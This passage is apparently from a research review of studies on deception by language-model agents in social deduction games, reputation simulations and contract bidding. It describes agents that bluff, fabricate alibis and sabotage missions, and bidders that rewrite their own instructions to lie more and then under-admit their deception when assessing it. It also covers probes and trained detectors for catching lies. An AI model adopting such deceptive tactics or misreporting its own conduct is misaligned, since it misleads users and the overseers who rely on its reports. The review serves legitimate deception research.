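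A group that makes up its mind too early can also hold a liar back, which is why the dominant liar failed in half of its runs.

Larger groups also develop false consensus. In *Upscaling Reputation Communication Simulations*, Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022) ran 100 games with 50 ordinary agents, who preferred to talk to friends and acquaintances and could address several listeners at once. To measure how much two agents agreed, they subtracted 0.5 from each agent's opinion of every group member, multiplied the two results for each member, and added up the products. A positive total means that the two agents' opinions mostly lean the same way. They compared each agent's opinions with the truth in the same way.

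Only 8% of pairs disagreed overall, while 22% of agents (or 28%, as another figure in the same paper implies) disagreed overall with the truth. Agents therefore agreed with one another more than with the truth, even though none of them used a special strategy to manipulate the group.

The least honest of the 50 agents had more contacts and was better informed than average, but its opinions matched other agents' less closely. Kainz and colleagues explain that dishonesty helped it make friends, who brought it news, while it shared little of what it knew. Part of this advantage is automatic, since only the other agents hear its lies.

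Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022) also simulated 50 agents in *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation*. They likewise report that hiding its opinion helps an agent trade in information, and that a false image can boost its reputation.

### Reputations among language models

Language-model agents can form reputations without a programmed rule for updating them. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon. Nearly half of the games had five players, three loyal and two saboteurs, and the rest had six to ten players. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission and everyone votes on it. A saboteur on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The loyal side needs three successful missions, but the saboteurs can still win after that by identifying Merlin, a loyal player who knows who the saboteurs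 are.

In most of the games, agents could remember earlier ones. After each game they learned everybody's role and wrote notes about the other players, which they could read in later games.

One group of five played 50 games in a row, and its members referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. By game 20, the notes contained the most praise for Alice and Diana and the least for Bob and Eve. From then on, Alice and Diana got 46% more places on approved teams, or 38% more excluding the times leaders chose themselves.

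The players had little reason for this preference. All five agents ran the same model, and the game dealt the roles at random each time, so Alice was as likely as Eve to be a saboteur in the next game. When Alice was a saboteur, her good reputation would have helped her get onto a team. Some agents noticed the danger. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

A record of how each player behaves in each role would be more useful than a general reputation. The agents seem to keep one in their notes, since they called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he was loyal and never when he was a saboteur. But they knew his role when they wrote the notes, so the difference may be hindsight. Asking the agents for their descriptions before revealing the roles would settle this.

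Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, in groups of five to ten. The saboteurs won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. This suggests that memory helped the loyal players, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

Saboteurs sometimes let early missions succeed to gain trust and then sabotaged later ones, like the enemy in Sobel's theory. They did this in 75% of games (nine of 12) when the model's reasoning effort was set to medium or high, compared with 36% at the low setting. Ellawela attributes the increase to reasoning effort. Memory can't explain it, because the agents had memory in all 12 of those games and in most of the low-effort games.

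There were too few games to tell whether waiting helped. Ellawela's figures for guesses at Merlin imply that saboteurs won five of six games at low effort, five of six at medium effort and all six at high effort.

### When permission to lie seemed to help

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put 20 agents running GPT-5 mini in a game about shared resources. Each agent had polluting industry, green industry and an army. Polluting industry used up a shared biosphere, and so did any part of an army that green industry didn't offset. Agents could attack neighbours to take their industry, and an agent that lost all its industry was eliminated. The game ended after 40 turns, or earlier if the biosphere ran out, in which case everyone lost. The instructions led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could restore the biosphere.

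In the main experiments, each agent announced to its neighbours whom it would attack on the next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else. The table shows each type's share of all announcements.

| Type of lie | Announcement | Action | Share when the prompt didn't mention lying | Share when the prompt allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
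| Bluff | An attack | No attack | About 26% | About 30% |
| Diversion | An attack on one agent | An attack on another | 17% | 34% |
| Backstab | No attack | An attack | 2% or less | 2% or less |
| All lies | | | 44% | 65% |

These figures probably overstate lying, because a broken announcement is a lie only if the agent didn't mean it at the time. An agent might sincerely announce an attack and then change its mind because its target had built a larger army. This weakens Bhandary and colleagues' conclusion that deception emerged without permission. The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deception, since permission to lie shouldn't make agents change their plans more often.

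Permission to lie went with better outcomes for the group, and so did a memory of how often each neighbour had kept its word.

| | Agents surviving | Biosphere remaining | Attacks per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying not mentioned, no memory | 26% | 40% | 312–321 |
| Lying not mentioned, memory | 32% | 54% | 312–321 |
| Lying allowed, no memory | 40% | 46% | 344–345 |
| Lying allowed, memory | 47% | 61% | 344–345 |

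The survival rate must include agents that were still standing when the biosphere collapsed, although the rules count them as losers. Otherwise it could not have been 65% in games without announcements, since the biosphere ran out in 40% of those games. Announcing attacks reduced the share of games that ended in collapse to 7%, but also cut the survival rate to 35%. Allowing agents to lie reversed only part of that drop in survival.

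That suggests one way lies could help. Bhandary and colleagues think announcements concentrated the attacks, which eliminated many agents but left a core of survivors. If Lev's neighbours believed that one of them was about to attack him, the others could join in while his army was weak. Diversions would make the announcements less reliable, so the attacks might spread out and eliminate fewer agents. The extra fighting could also have protected the biosphere, because a successful attack destroys soldiers on both sides and large armies use up the biosphere.

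Nobody has tested this explanation. The sentence permitting lies might also have changed how the agents played in other ways. Researchers could check by keeping the prompt the same and secretly replacing some honest announcements with false ones. The study came out of a one-week workshop and used a single model, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the result.

Memory left the agents' total rate of lying about the same but made backstabbing, which was already rare, even rarer. The share of games ending in collapse fell from 13% to none. A record of broken promises therefore seems to have discouraged only the most direct betrayal, and the larger benefits of memory must have come from something else.

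### When reputation restrains a liar

Reputation restrains a liar only if lies come to light. In the investment example, the listener always discovers a lie. Suppose instead that the listener discovers it with probability d, and that the second stake is v times the first. Waiting earns the enemy v − 1. Lying at once earns 1, plus v if the lie stays hidden, which makes 1 + (1 − d)v on average. The enemy therefore waits only if

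v > 2/d.

If the listener discovers every lie, the enemy lies in both rounds unless the second stake is more than twice the first. If the listener notices only one lie in ten, which is how often most liars blush in the reputation game, the second stake has to be more than 20 times the first. Otherwise the enemy lies in both rounds and usually keeps its reputation.

The record must also measure whether the speaker was honest. Listeners in the reputation game partly reward agreement, which liars can fake more easily than honest agents can achieve it. The agents in the resource game had a more reliable record because it compared announcements with actions. Past honesty is useful evidence only if the speaker's incentives are still the same. In Avalon, the players learned the full truth after every game, but a player's past loyalty did not predict their next role.

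When these conditions fail, a good reputation makes a liar more dangerous, because listeners who sensibly trust reputable speakers more will also trust its lies more. Enßlin and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's power by how far its reputation exceeds its honesty. The clever liar scores 0.4 on this measure, while the most honest agent in the runs with an ordinary liar scores about −0.3.

A listener can limit the damage by keeping the stakes small. In the investment example, the listener might be able to split the $5 choice into five separate $1 choices. Waiting would then cost the enemy $1 and earn it only $1 later, so the enemy would do best to lie at once and lose the listener's trust. The enemy's profit would fall from $4 to $1, and the listener's average gain would rise from $2 to $3.20.

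## Do language-model agents lie better than they detect lies?

Some researchers suspect that as language models improve, their ability to lie improves faster than their ability to detect lies. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) suggests this based on 30 simulated games, and *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) adopts it as a guiding hypothesis. In both studies, language models played social deduction games, in which a minority of hidden liars deceives the majority, who try to identify them.

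These games suit the question because the experimenter knows everyone's role. If Anna accuses Lev of being a werewolf, the experimenter can check whether she is right. The rules also give the minority a clear reason to deceive.

However, a speaker's role doesn't settle whether a particular statement is a lie. A werewolf may tell the truth to gain trust, and a language model may say something false by mistake. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) includes a sample turn in which an impostor's notes still place it in the medical bay after it has moved to another room. If it then told a meeting that it was in the medical bay, the statement would be false, but the agent might believe it.

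Researchers therefore have to decide what to count as deception. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) count everything a mafia player says as deception. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to look for 23 kinds of deceptive act, some of them physical. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Game | Players | Number of games | What counts as deception |
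|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvo | The Traitors | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3 | 30 | No labels, only votes and survival |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | Among Us | 18 models | 2,054 | Winning as an impostor |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Werewolf | Model not named | 100 | Whatever the speaker privately calls deceptive |
| Kao and colleagues | Mafia | GPT-4o, compared with people | 35 (and 28 with people) | Everything the mafia say |
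| Milkowski and Weninger | Among Us | Llama 3.2 | 1,100 | Gemini's label for each utterance |
| Ahn and colleagues | Among Us, built in Minecraft | 2 models, then 12 | 192, then 1,152 | Labels from Qwen3.6-27B |

### Players, readers and probes

"Detection" also means different things in these studies, depending on who or what is doing the detecting.

A fellow player follows the discussion during the game and has to vote before the truth is revealed. It has been told its own role and may have seen something useful. An outside reader gets the transcript and has no stake in the result. A probe is a statistical classifier applied to the speaker's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes and produces text.

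A lie that fits everything the listeners know might fool every player and every reader, yet still be detectable from the speaker's activations. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that language models are good at detecting one another's lies. The probe also needs access to those activations, which an opponent wouldn't normally have.

### How well do fellow players detect lies?

Each game of The Traitors has ten agents, three of them traitors. Every night the traitors eliminate one of the faithful players, and every day the survivors talk and then vote one player out. The game reveals the role of anyone who leaves. Agents keep notes on suspicions, alliances and events within a game, but unlike the agents in the repeated Avalon games, they remember nothing from earlier games.

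Curvo ran ten games with each model, using the same model for traitors and faithful. The last row of the table shows the calculated result if the group voted out a random player every day.

| Model | Traitors who survived | Faithful players' votes that named a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |
| Random choice | 65% | 38% on the first day |

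GPT-4o's faithful players were much worse than chance at identifying the traitors, so something was misleading them. The other two models did better than chance. The idea that lying improves faster than detection therefore rests on GPT-4o alone, and Curvo calls the results preliminary.

The comparison is also a problem because, when a model plays against itself, its detectors fail whenever its liars succeed. GPT-4o's 93% and 10% therefore measure the same contest, and either skilled traitors or gullible faithful players could produce them. Pairing GPT-4o traitors with DeepSeek-V3 listeners, and the reverse, would help to separate these two explanations.

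Some of the traitors' success may not have required deception. They knew who their partners were, and in these games they always voted together. GPT-4o's faithful players agreed with each other less than the other models' did, so the traitors' three votes could often decide who left.

The games also provide little evidence about how trust develops. In GPT-4o's games, about three of the seven faithful players survived, as happens when the group votes out a faithful player on each of the first two days and the traitors win. Most agents would then have had only one earlier vote to learn from. Agents changed their votes between rounds 84% to 97% of the time, which Curvo reads as volatile trust, but an agent has to change its vote if its previous target is gone.

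Agarwal and colleagues measure detection more directly, by asking players about each statement. Their games have four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who can inspect one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the other players record whether they think it was. These are the totals.

| | Others called it deceptive | Others called it honest | Total |
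|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker called it deceptive | 702 | 526 | 1,228 |
| Speaker called it honest | 213 | 270 | 483 |
| Total | 915 | 796 | 1,711 |

The players called 57% of deceptive statements deceptive, but also 44% of truthful ones. An accusation therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, hardly better than the 1.2 for people in lie-detection experiments. About 77% of accusations were correct, but only because speakers had labeled 72% of the statements deceptive. Calling every statement deceptive would have been 72% accurate. The players were 57% accurate by these counts and 52% accurate according to Agarwal and colleagues.

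The speakers' labels are also strange, because villagers called 71% of their own statements deceptive, nearly the same share as werewolves (76%). Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers admitted to hedging and leaving things out. If so, a listener who correctly judged that a villager was on its side could still fail this test.

Other figures in the study conflict. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceptive in 31% of their turns, but the results section analyses 324 statements, over two-thirds of them deceptive. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would amount to ten games. In another table, 60% of statements are classed as honest, and players flagged 51% of honest statements but 40% of complete fabrications. According to the text, players catch fabrications more reliably than omissions, but the table shows the opposite.

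Detection looks close to guessing on any of these figures, but that doesn't establish that the agents were better at lying. The 31% measures how often werewolves lied, not how well they lied, and the 52% measures how often listeners were right.

We can't use win rates to compare lying with detection either, because the rules favour the werewolves. They won 70 of the 100 games and the villagers won 10, with no winner in the rest. But ignoring the seer and the doctor, the werewolves would win 77% of games if the group ejected a random player each day, so that neither lying nor detection affected the vote. They would win 87% of the time if the first person ejected was a villager, which has a probability of 5/7, and 53% of the time if it was a werewolf.

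Detection might improve as players gather evidence. Agarwal and colleagues report that average suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62% over the rounds. But at the end of the game, villagers suspected werewolves (46%) less than their allies, the seer (54%) and the doctor (52%).

### Can an outside reader tell?

Kao and colleagues compared how well models and people lie by giving GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of Mafia games played by each. They removed the players' roles from the transcripts and asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the two mafia members in each game. The human games came from an earlier study that recruited players online.

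| | GPT-4o players | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Reader named at least one mafia member | 52% | 59% |
| Same result from random guessing | 38% | 40% |
| Reader named both | 8% | 13% |
| Same result from random guessing | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. The human games were slightly smaller on average, which made guessing easier. Compared with guessing, the reader did 14 points better on the GPT-4o games and 18 points better on the human ones. The averages count each game up to four times, once for each day the reader saw, and a gap this size could easily be due to chance even if every count were a separate game. By the fourth day the order had reversed, with the reader finding a mafia member in 78% of the GPT-4o games and 62.5% of the human ones, though only 17 games lasted that long.

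The GPT-4o transcripts are much longer than the human ones. GPT-4o players wrote about 110 words per message and roughly 30,000 per game, while people wrote about six per message and 430 per game. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length confused the reader, because its accuracy rose as it saw more days. But each day also adds votes and deaths, which could have helped the reader enough to hide any confusion caused by the extra text.

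The reader also used evidence other than language. In one explanation, it suspected a player partly because others had kept voting for him, so it can adopt the players' suspicions, including mistaken ones.

Other readers have done somewhat better. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. They compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, leaving out special roles such as the seer. Five language models acting as judges were 61% to 70% accurate.

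Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues told six models that they were werewolves but gave them a villager's aim in speaking and kept the public state of the game the same. The models' language still became more certain. A reader can therefore detect signs of a role in statements that aren't lies. Cui and colleagues note that they did not verify whether any statement was true.

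### What does a probe detect?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on text from models that were told to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on Among Us. They measured how often a probe rated a random deceptive example as more deceptive than a random honest one, which would be 50% with guessing. The figure was usually above 95%. By the same measure, the players' suspicion in WOLF reached only 55% to 58%.

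The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the games and labels differ. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's label for deception closely follows the impostor role, which the prompt assigns. A probe might therefore be detecting that the prompt has cast the model as an impostor, whether or not the model is currently lying. They acknowledge that their methods might work for an uninteresting reason like this.

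*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 6,464 Among Us statements to distinguish probes that detect lies from probes that only recognise impostors. The set includes true and false statements from both impostors and crewmates. Crewmates rarely lie, so a model produced all 1,616 of their false statements by replaying the situation with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood. A probe that only recognised impostors would fail on these statements. They are still artificial, since no crewmate chose to lie.

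If probes do recognise lies, that is evidence against the broad claim that lying is ahead of detection. But probes don't help the players, who still have only the conversation and what they have seen to judge by.

### Vague talk, false claims and silent tricks

Milkowski and Weninger relied on another language model, Gemini, to label the deceptive utterances in their Among Us games. Gemini labelled 91.2% as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and couldn't classify the rest. On a sample of 50 utterances, it agreed with human labels 86% of the time, more often than two people agreed with each other (73%).

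But Milkowski and Weninger list no category for honest speech. They also compare deception between the two roles, so Gemini seems to have labelled crewmates' utterances as well. It would then have had to label an innocent player's "I didn't really see what happened" as equivocation. The 91.2% may therefore measure vague talk more than deception.

The players also made few factual claims. Gemini classified 98% of utterances as directives, such as suggestions about where to go next. Claims about what was true made up only 1.7% of impostors' utterances and 0.5% of crewmates'. An agent that hardly asserts anything has little chance to assert something false. (Even this finding is shaky, because Gemini gave the same speech-act label in all three runs for only 41% of utterances.)

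Ahn and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their counts for the first 192 games add up to 4,492 verbal deceptions, of which 4,124 (92%) were falsifications and only 62 were equivocations. Part of the difference could come from the models used, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, or from the worked examples of deceptive tactics included in half of the impostor set-ups. The labels also matter, because they cover eight kinds of falsification and only two of equivocation. It is still unclear whether language models lie more often than they evade.

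Physical deception was more common than verbal deception, making up 6,691 of the 11,183 deceptive acts, or about 60%. Impostors followed victims, pretended to carry out tasks, waited until nobody was watching before they killed, and walked away from bodies without reporting them. Someone reading only the meeting transcript would have missed all of these acts.

Killing without witnesses and fleeing afterwards had the strongest correlations with winning (0.43 and 0.41). Impostors win mainly by killing, so anything that goes with a kill will also go with winning. Ahn and colleagues accept that some of these acts may reflect skill at the game more than deception.

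The evidence on whether faking tasks helps impostors is mixed. In the 192 games, faking tasks had almost no correlation with winning (−0.07). When Ahn and colleagues later compared the three best and three worst impostors among 12 models, the best faked 12.6 tasks per game and the worst faked 1.9. Six models from the two extremes are too few to show that faking tasks caused the difference in performance.

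Milkowski and Weninger found no reliable link between any form of deceptive talk and winning. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections, which they interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

### Do stronger models improve more at lying?

To compare models with different opponents, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso mixed 18 models in games with five crewmates and two impostors. Each model got one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Elo ratings, which are best known from chess, predict the result of a contest from the difference between the two sides:

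probability that the impostor wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400)),

where I is the impostor's rating and C is the crewmates' average. An impostor rated 100 points higher than the crewmates should win 64% of the time. Ratings rise after a win and fall after a loss, and they move further when the result is unexpected.

Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models. As crewmates, they were about as good as smaller models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in frontier models is improving deception more than detection.

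Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks, so their rating doesn't measure only detection. A crewmate is also only a fifth of its team, while an impostor is half, so a model that detects lies very well may still lose because its four teammates vote badly. Even if models differed equally in both skills, their crewmate ratings would probably be closer together than their impostor ratings.

Ahn and colleagues also paired different models but came to a different conclusion. Each of 12 models played as the impostors against each of the 12 as the crewmates, eight times per pairing. Models that won more as impostors also tended to win more as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. This fits a general improvement in ability better than an improvement in lying alone.

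Their crewmates' success doesn't measure detection well either. Crewmates won 105 of the earlier 192 games, but only seven of those wins came from voting out the impostors, and the other 98 came from finishing their tasks. The correlation may therefore mean that a model good at getting around a Minecraft map is good at it in either role.

Win rates also depend on the software around the model. When Ahn and colleagues changed only the crewmates' memory and planning, GPT-4.1-mini's win rate as an impostor fell from 60% to 25%, while Qwen3.6-27B's rose from 44% to 52%. All the agents also had a map of everyone's last known position. When impostors had only a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games, so those games hardly tested their skill at deceiving.

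The claim that lying improves faster than lie detection is therefore neither proven nor disproven. A fair test would have each model lie to the same panel of listeners, then judge the same collection of lies. It would also need a common standard, because fooling 60% of listeners and catching 60% of lies do not obviously take equal skill. Researchers could use people as that standard by comparing how often a model fools people with how often people fool the model, and tracking both rates across generations of models.

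Such a test should use newer models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 date from 2024. Ahn and colleagues included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The test should also separate a model's ability to deceive from its inclination to do so. Curvo prompted the traitors to deceive, and even an impostor given only the rules has to deceive to play well. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would lie when its task didn't call for it.

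### Do the liars model their listeners?

A convincing lie doesn't require a theory of mind. Language models are trained on many stories and games in which suspects give alibis, so they could produce a plausible alibi without modeling what anyone in this game believes.

Killing only when nobody is watching seems to be the best evidence that impostors consider other minds, but it could come from either just level-1 reasoning about what others can see or a simple rule of never killing in company. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's prompt practically supplies this rule, since it includes a warning that everyone in the room will know who the killer is.

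Agents' private notes also suggest that they may choose what they say to fit others' beliefs. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a werewolf notes that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, while telling the group that Raj's hesitation is suspicious. The werewolf is reasoning about Emma's role, but this doesn't establish that it chose its words to fit what anyone believed.

Ahn and colleagues found weak evidence the other way. They gave some impostors a separate model that updated a set of beliefs about each player at every step, and gave others only a record of recent events. The impostors with only the record won slightly more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An agent can also work out what others believe from such a record, so the result doesn't show that modelling others' beliefs is useless.

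The second finding comes from *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which adds a Jester, a role that in games of this kind usually wins by being voted out. How often players described their own statements as deceptive depended on their role and didn't change as the game went on. A liar that noticed growing suspicion might be expected to change how often it lied, but it could instead change what it said, which a count of lies would miss.

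*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures the listener's response by recording an observer's beliefs about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation in Werewolf. This shows whether a message changed a belief, which is closer to the definition of deception than whether an agent won or lost.

Researchers could combine this with the method of the marble-game experiment, in which speakers changed their lies to fit what the listener could see. Suppose Pavel is an impostor who has just killed someone in the electrical room. In one version of the game, Anna saw him go in and he knows it. In the other, nobody saw him. If Pavel says he was in the medical bay both times, he is probably giving a standard alibi. If he admits to Anna that he was in the electrical room but says he was repairing the wiring, and uses the medical bay alibi only when nobody saw him,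 he is fitting the lie to what she knows.

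## Do liars or detectors improve faster when language-model agents learn from play?

Most of the language models in the games described so far did not improve with play, because nothing in one game changed how they played the next. An arms race needs agents that learn. Some researchers have let language models rewrite their own instructions after a contest, and others have trained them with rewards for misleading other players or for identifying the liar.

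Improvement on one side alone doesn't prove there is an arms race, because a liar that wins more often after practice may only have learned to beat one opponent that never changes.

### How to tell a race from a cycle

To test both sides, an experimenter would save a copy of the liars and a copy of the detectors after each stage of training, then play every generation of liars against every generation of detectors. In an arms race, each side would beat the other side's earlier generations but not its current one.

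The table shows how a race would differ from a one-sided gain and from a cycle. All the win rates are invented.

| Share of games won by the liars | Race | Only liars improve | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars 1 against detectors 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Liars 2 against detectors 2 | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Liars 3 against detectors 3 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Liars 3 against detectors 2 | 70% | 80% | 70% |
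| Liars 3 against detectors 1 | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Liars 2 against detectors 3 | 30% | 65% | 30% |
| Liars 1 against detectors 3 | 10% | 50% | 70% |

Liars and detectors both improve, but the improvement shows up only when the newest liars play the oldest detectors or the newest detectors play the oldest liars. Games between current liars and current detectors don't show it, because the liars win half of them in every generation.

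In a cycle, third-generation liars beat second-generation detectors, as they would in an arms race, but lose to first-generation detectors. They have adapted to their latest opponent and can no longer fool an older one, much as strategies keep replacing one another in some evolutionary models. An experimenter who compared only neighbouring generations would mistake the cycle for an arms race.

### Liars that rewrite their own instructions

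In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so each has a reason to lie. The client knows only what the bidders say, while an auditor compares their claims with their true costs and abilities. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

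After a session, a bidder learned whether it had won and what the client thought. It then analysed the result and rewrote its own instructions, but the underlying model didn't change. In the neutral version of the experiment, the bidder got no advice about honesty. The table gives the averages for six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, when their instructions didn't mention deception.

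| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with a false claim | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The bidders were already making false claims in nearly nine sessions out of ten before they rewrote their instructions, though Ying and colleagues describe what happened as the spontaneous emergence of deception. After the rewriting, they made false claims more often, but the change in how often they won was more striking.

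That change is hard to interpret. The "before" figures are identical to those from an experiment in which each bidder sent a single proposal, but the sessions bidders learned from had five rounds. If the "after" sessions were longer too, the format may explain some of the rise. In another experiment, bidders that debated over several rounds without rewriting anything won from 16% to 80% of sessions, depending on the pairing. The single-proposal results are also odd, because a model's win rates as first and second bidder never add up to more than 16%, although the client had to choose one of the two. The paper doesn't explain who won the rest.

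Ying and colleagues also tested whether a strategy learned in one scenario worked in nine others. Bidders without a learned strategy won 11% to 22% of these contests. When the researchers had encouraged deception, Gemini and Qwen won all of them. When they had encouraged honesty, Qwen won 67%. The researchers conclude that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does.

One plausible reason is that a bidder can promise to meet every condition in any scenario, while an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can really offer. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the bidders encouraged to be honest still made false claims in about 40% of turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five such claims per session, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral version. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as extra rhetorical effort, though they define the measure as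 a count of deceptive claims.

The bidders' private reflections suggest that many of the lies were deliberate. In the neutral version, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns. When the researchers asked bidders to assess their own statements, they excused their lies as necessary to win, as following instructions, or as mere "bluffing". Bidders in the neutral and honest versions admitted all the deception the auditor had found. When encouraged to deceive, Gemini admitted only 67% of it and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception, but a bidder that had learned to lie might also lie when assessing itself, or might not count an authorised tactic as deception.

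Nobody in the contest adapted to the liar. Only one of the two bidders rewrote its instructions, and only once, while the client never learned anything. The client was instructed to consider whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the conditions, but it could not check those promises. It also never found out whether the shop was ready on time, so a liar had no reputation to lose. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their text-only setting leaves out long-term reputation, and that model judges may miss subtle manipulation. But human experts who applied the same criteria to 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time, so GPT-4o was probably no more gullible than a person in its place.

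These results therefore can't show that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. To test that, Ying and colleagues would have needed to introduce honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones and let the clients learn too.

### Detectors trained on liars that can't adapt

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 250 simplified Avalon games and used it to train detectors. Each game had three good players and two evil ones, and language models wrote all the dialogue.

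Each statement by a player other than the detector has a label for one of 37 tactics, some honest and some deceptive. Saad and colleagues sort the tactics by the speaker's social goal and how the statement relates to the truth. The table gives a tactic of each kind that only evil players use.

| Relation to the truth | Example | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Truthful misdirection | Gives accurate details that distract from what matters |
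| Framing | Cherry-picking | Presents only the favourable evidence |
| Careless | Technobabble | Uses jargon to sound credible |
| Counterfactual | Hard lying | Asserts the opposite of what the speaker knows |

One of the good players is the Investigator, who speaks last in each round and tries to identify the evil pair. The collection includes a reasoning trace for every round, in which the Investigator takes these steps:

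1. It explains each player's behaviour twice, once assuming that the player is good and once assuming that the player is evil.
2. It gives each player one of five levels of suspicion.
3. It estimates what each player believes.
4. For strong suspects only, it estimates how they are trying to influence what others believe.
5. It makes a statement to the group and names the players it thinks are evil.

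The fourth step is level-2 reasoning because the Investigator models what the suspect believes about its listeners. After one failed mission, for example, the Investigator infers that an evil player expects the confusion to delay an accusation.

GPT-5.4 wrote some of these traces with a version of recursive contemplation, a prompting method for Avalon that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. The model first judges each player from that player's perspective, then revises its judgement by considering how the other players would see things. This revision happens within a single game and doesn't teach the model anything for the next one.

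Saad and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on 225 of the games. The model first learned to imitate the traces. It then made 16 attempts at each round and received rewards for good ones, including a reward for naming the right players. They tested it on the remaining 25 games and counted a game as solved if the model's final answer named both evil players and nobody else.

| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
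|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

The best version was trained only once. The results are more reassuring for a version that didn't have to label tactics, which solved 15 to 17 games in each of three training runs, up from six before training. Its performance depended heavily on the choice of rewards. With an earlier set, it solved about eight games and named about three players per round, although every game had only two evil ones.

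The detectors may also have learned habits specific to these artificial liars. Saad and colleagues assigned a tactic to each statement before a model wrote it, and reserved some tactics for one side. From their counts, 91% of the good players' statements used tactics that evil players never used, such as sharing evidence. A detector could therefore do well by recognising these tactics, but a liar that could adapt would start sharing evidence too.

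Twenty games between human players provide a harder test. The best trained version solved seven, and the untrained model solved four with the same prompt. But the untrained model averaged eight with a different prompt, and training didn't improve on that. Saad and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of evil players caught. Over all rounds of the human games, it rose from 0.43–0.46 before training to 0.53–0.60 after. The trained detectors gained mainly by naming more players. Accusing all five candidates in every round would have scored 0.57.

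The paper's experiments measure only whether a detector can identify the liars. They don't test whether it would avoid being misled when playing the game itself, although the paper's title is about helping agents resist deception. The liars appear only in a fixed set of transcripts, so they can't respond to the detector.

### Which skill is easier to teach?

In *Evolving Deception*, only a liar learned, and in *AVCORP*, only a detector did. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) taught the same five models to lie and to detect lies, but in separate experiments.

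To practice detection, a model saw part of a Werewolf game and earned a reward for naming the hidden wolves. To practice deception, it played the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a shorter game. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to get the others to vote for somebody else. The model chose a scapegoat and earned a reward when the other players voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The table shows the approximate gains, assuming both are in percentage points.

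| Model | Gain in naming the wolves | Gain in steering votes to a scapegoat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 21 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 9 | 29 |

Four of the five models gained more at detection, while DeepSeek-7B gained far more at deception. The two columns measure different things in different games, so their points aren't directly comparable. Still, the results are some evidence against the idea that deception always improves faster.

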